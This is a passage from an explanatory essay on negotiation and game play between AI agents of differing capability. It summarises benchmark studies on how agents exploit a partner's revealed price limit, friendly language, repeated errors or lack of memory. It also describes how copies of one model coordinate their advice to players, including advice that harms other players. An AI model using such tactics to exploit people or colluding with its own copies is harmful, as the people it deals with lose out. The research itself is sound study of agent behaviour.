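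The sellers understood the information, and their written reasoning often identified the buyer's priorities correctly. They used it to give the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was about the same as when the buyer conceded instead. The first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much the two sides cared about price did. Requiring the agents to name something they wanted in exchange for each concession didn't make their deals more efficient, and the talks failed more often.

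*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. In its test, TERMS-Bench, 13 models haggled over a single price with a program that had a hidden price limit, degree of urgency and attitude. Where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 took on average 69% of the difference between the two sides' limits, and GPT-4o mini, a much older and weaker model, took 19%.

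The researchers then gave some models the exact probabilities that a perfect statistician would assign to the program's hidden traits. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a calculated near-ideal strategy. It closed 18% of the gap for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with the probabilities.

How much an agent gains depends heavily on which fact it learns. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-5 how the program worked, how urgently the program sought a deal and its attitude. GPT-5's share rose from 56% to 64%, about a fifth of the possible gain. When they also revealed the program's price limit, its share rose to 97%. GPT-4o mini took 18% with the same information.

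Using a known price limit takes very little reasoning, since the agent only has to offer slightly better terms than the limit. GPT-5 could do this, but GPT-4o mini couldn't. So the difficulty of turning knowledge into profit protects a weaker agent only while its limit is secret. If it reveals the limit, as some of Zhu and colleagues' buyers revealed their budgets, a strong partner would gain much more than a weak one, which makes exploitation more likely. However, the TERMS-Bench program didn't reject deals for being unfair. A stronger agent would have less to gain from a partner that refused very unequal offers, as many people did when they faced extortioners.

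### Many copies of one model

AI agents are less varied than the people in a cognitive hierarchy because many of them run on the same few models. If one copy of a model has a habit that a partner can exploit, the others probably have it too.

In the 11–20 game, if everyone else were a copy of a model that always asks for 18, a player who asked for 17 would earn 37 shekels every time, compared with an average of 24.7 for the best request in the mixed population described earlier. The player could also learn the model's habit from one copy and use it against all the others. On TERMS-Bench, each model kept much the same bargaining style with six different kinds of opponent, so what a player learned about a model in one negotiation might well apply in others. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether an opponent could profit from knowing a model's style.

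Copies of an AI model can also gain by coordinating. In *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026), each AI model advises a share of the players and tries to maximise their combined payoff. The players always follow the advice and don't know which model is advising anyone else.

In one game, ten players each pick a number from 1 to 100. If exactly four players pick the same number, those four share a prize of 100. If two groups of exactly four form, all eight players share the prize. One model advises five of the players, a second advises four, and a third advises one.

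The model that advises four players tells them all to pick the same random number. The model that advises five does this with four of its players and gives the fifth a different number, because a group of five would win nothing. Usually both groups of four succeed, and each group wins 50 in total. The model with five players divides its winnings among all five, who average 9.998, while the other model's four players average 12.25. The third model's only player gets nothing. None of the three models can do better by changing only its own advice.

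However, the player who gets nothing has hardly lost anything, because if all ten players had picked independently at random, a group of exactly four would have formed in only about 2 of every 10,000 games. Players from the other two models earn more because they can coordinate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that advises a minority of players can harm the rest. Suppose two cooperators lose 2 each, two defectors lose 4 each, and a lone defector loses nothing while the cooperator loses 5. A model that advises 90% of the players recommends cooperation, because they mostly meet each other. A model that advises the other 10% recommends defection. The cooperators then lose 2.3 on average, compared with 2 if they met only each other, and the defectors lose 0.4. The minority's model doesn't need to be more capable or to recognise the players it harms. But the cooperators still do better than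 they would without advice, because players who chose independently would all defect and lose 4 each.

A larger share can also be an advantage. In another game, where players win by matching the majority, players advised by the model with the larger share always earn more on average. Shaki and colleagues therefore find no general rule about the best share. They also prove that sharing an adviser makes no difference in a single game if each model advises players in only one role, such as buyers.

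When the same models advise people over many rounds, almost any division of the gains is possible, provided each model's players get more than the minimum the other models could force on them. The threat of later punishment can support equal cooperation or a very unequal arrangement. The main difficulty is identifying which model broke an agreement, since players see what others did but not which model advised them. Copies of a model make targeting easier and allow some new forms of exploitation, but the evidence so far is theoretical, and the more capable model doesn't necessarily gain the advantage.

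### Thinking time that an owner can buy

Alaoui and Penta found that people reason further when more money is at stake. The owner of an AI agent can decide in advance how far it reasons by choosing a higher reasoning setting and paying for the extra computing time. In principle, that could help a weaker agent keep up or a stronger one pull further ahead.

So far, neither effect looks large. Zhang and colleagues used the highest reasoning setting wherever a model had one, and the 12 newer models on TERMS-Bench still took between 52% and 69% of the amount at stake. In the betting games described earlier, more thinking time clearly helped only one of four models.

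The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. When Zhang and Sarkar had four models infer an opponent's level, each was more accurate in trials where its reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected it to do. Qwen's accuracy was about 30% in those trials and 12% in the others. This doesn't prove that reasoning about the opponent's expectations caused the higher accuracy, and the scoring problem affects these figures too.

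Once the stronger agent is a step ahead, a bigger reasoning budget may help the weaker agent more than the stronger one. Testing this would require raising only the weaker agent's budget in a mixed pair, which no experiment described so far has done.

### Habits from training

People bring ideas about fairness to experiments. Language models acquire comparable habits when developers train them to follow instructions and be helpful. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, compared versions of Qwen 2.5 models with and without this training. In a public goods game, the trained versions contributed more in the first round and still did in the second half. These models are small and old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current ones.

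In the car negotiations, both agents were copies of the same model, yet the sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while the buyers tended to hold out. The model may have picked up the idea that a seller should satisfy a customer. If so, the same agent could be easier to exploit as a seller than as a buyer.

Such a habit can hurt a model when its opponent uses friendly language. All 13 models on TERMS-Bench took a smaller share, by 1 to 7 percentage points, when the program's messages reflected its real attitude than when they gave nothing away. The difference was statistically clear for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to models conceding too much after warm messages and reacting badly to pressure. An opponent can easily write warm messages that don't reflect its real attitude.

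An AI agent's bargaining habits don't closely follow its capability. Gemma 4 31B, a small model, took 64% of the amount at stake on TERMS-Bench, while GPT-5.4 took 53%. GPT-5.4 stayed polite, made a series of small concessions and tended to settle at the other side's price. Gemma started at a moderate price, made one substantial concession and closed the deal.

Exploitation is less likely when the stronger agent tends to be generous, but more likely when the weaker one does, as Llama seemed to in the Diner's Dilemma. Yao and colleagues showed that an owner can change some of this behavior through instructions.

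### Fewer slips, but still errors of judgment

In the Heidelberg experiments, accidental defections made cooperation less valuable, and the more able players punished defectors more harshly. AI agents seem to make fewer slips of this kind. On TERMS-Bench, seven of the 13 models never broke a basic rule, such as accepting a price worse than their own limit, and the highest rate among the other six was about 2% of negotiations. GPT-4o mini was one of the seven, but it did badly because it rejected too many good deals and reached agreement in only 52% of the negotiations where one was possible.

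This makes cooperation between unequal agents more stable, because the stronger agent has less reason to treat the weaker one harshly or avoid it. But TERMS-Bench measures rule-breaking in haggling, not how often agents lose their place in a strategy such as tit-for-tat.

Weaker models still make errors of judgment, as they did in the supply-chain negotiations and the betting games. These errors may be easier to exploit than accidental slips, because a model is likely to repeat them in the same situation. A partner can wait for that situation to recur, or create it.

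### Learning that ends with the conversation

People who keep playing the same game often improve, as Rampal's newcomers did. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so it can learn about a partner only from the text in its context window.

*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what kind of learning this is. In the main experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5 decided whether to join a shared project at an announced price. Each copy had a private value for the project, and joining paid more when others joined too. In equilibrium, the number who join depends only on the current price, so the order of earlier prices shouldn't matter.

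Seeing three earlier rounds cut the typical error from 11.1 participants to 5.6 when prices rose steadily and the payoff depended strongly on others joining. In one pattern where prices swung up and down, the error with history was 14.2, about the same as the 14.0 in a baseline with no history. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model was extending trends more than reasoning about the other participants.

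The results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. With a second pattern of swings, the error with history was only 8.8, so history can help even when prices don't follow a steady trend. The copies also didn't play the equilibrium to begin with, so even an excellent reasoner would have benefited from knowing what the others had done in earlier rounds.

Other evidence points to limited learning. The newer models on TERMS-Bench were no better at judging their opponent after ten rounds than at the start. In Teo's public goods game, the Qwen models' contributions stayed level or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's usually fall. The Qwen models also failed to defect in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. But Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models switched to defecting in the final round, so this lack of foresight may be limited to smaller or older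 models. Steady contributions also don't necessarily show a failure to learn, because a player whose partners keep contributing has seen no reason to stop.

Memory of earlier rounds can still improve play. It raised the estimated level of all six models in *CHBench*, in one case from 0.7 to 1.5.

Slow learning limits both agents. Without learning, the weaker agent can't catch up and the stronger one can't discover its partner's habits. Payoff gaps should then appear in the first round and stay about the same, as they did in the Diner's Dilemma, instead of growing as they did between students in the guessing game.

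When agents meet repeatedly, keeping records between conversations may matter more than capability. An agent that keeps no notes starts each negotiation as if it had never met its partner, so the same trick can work on it again. A less capable agent with a record of every past deal could therefore exploit a more capable one that has none.
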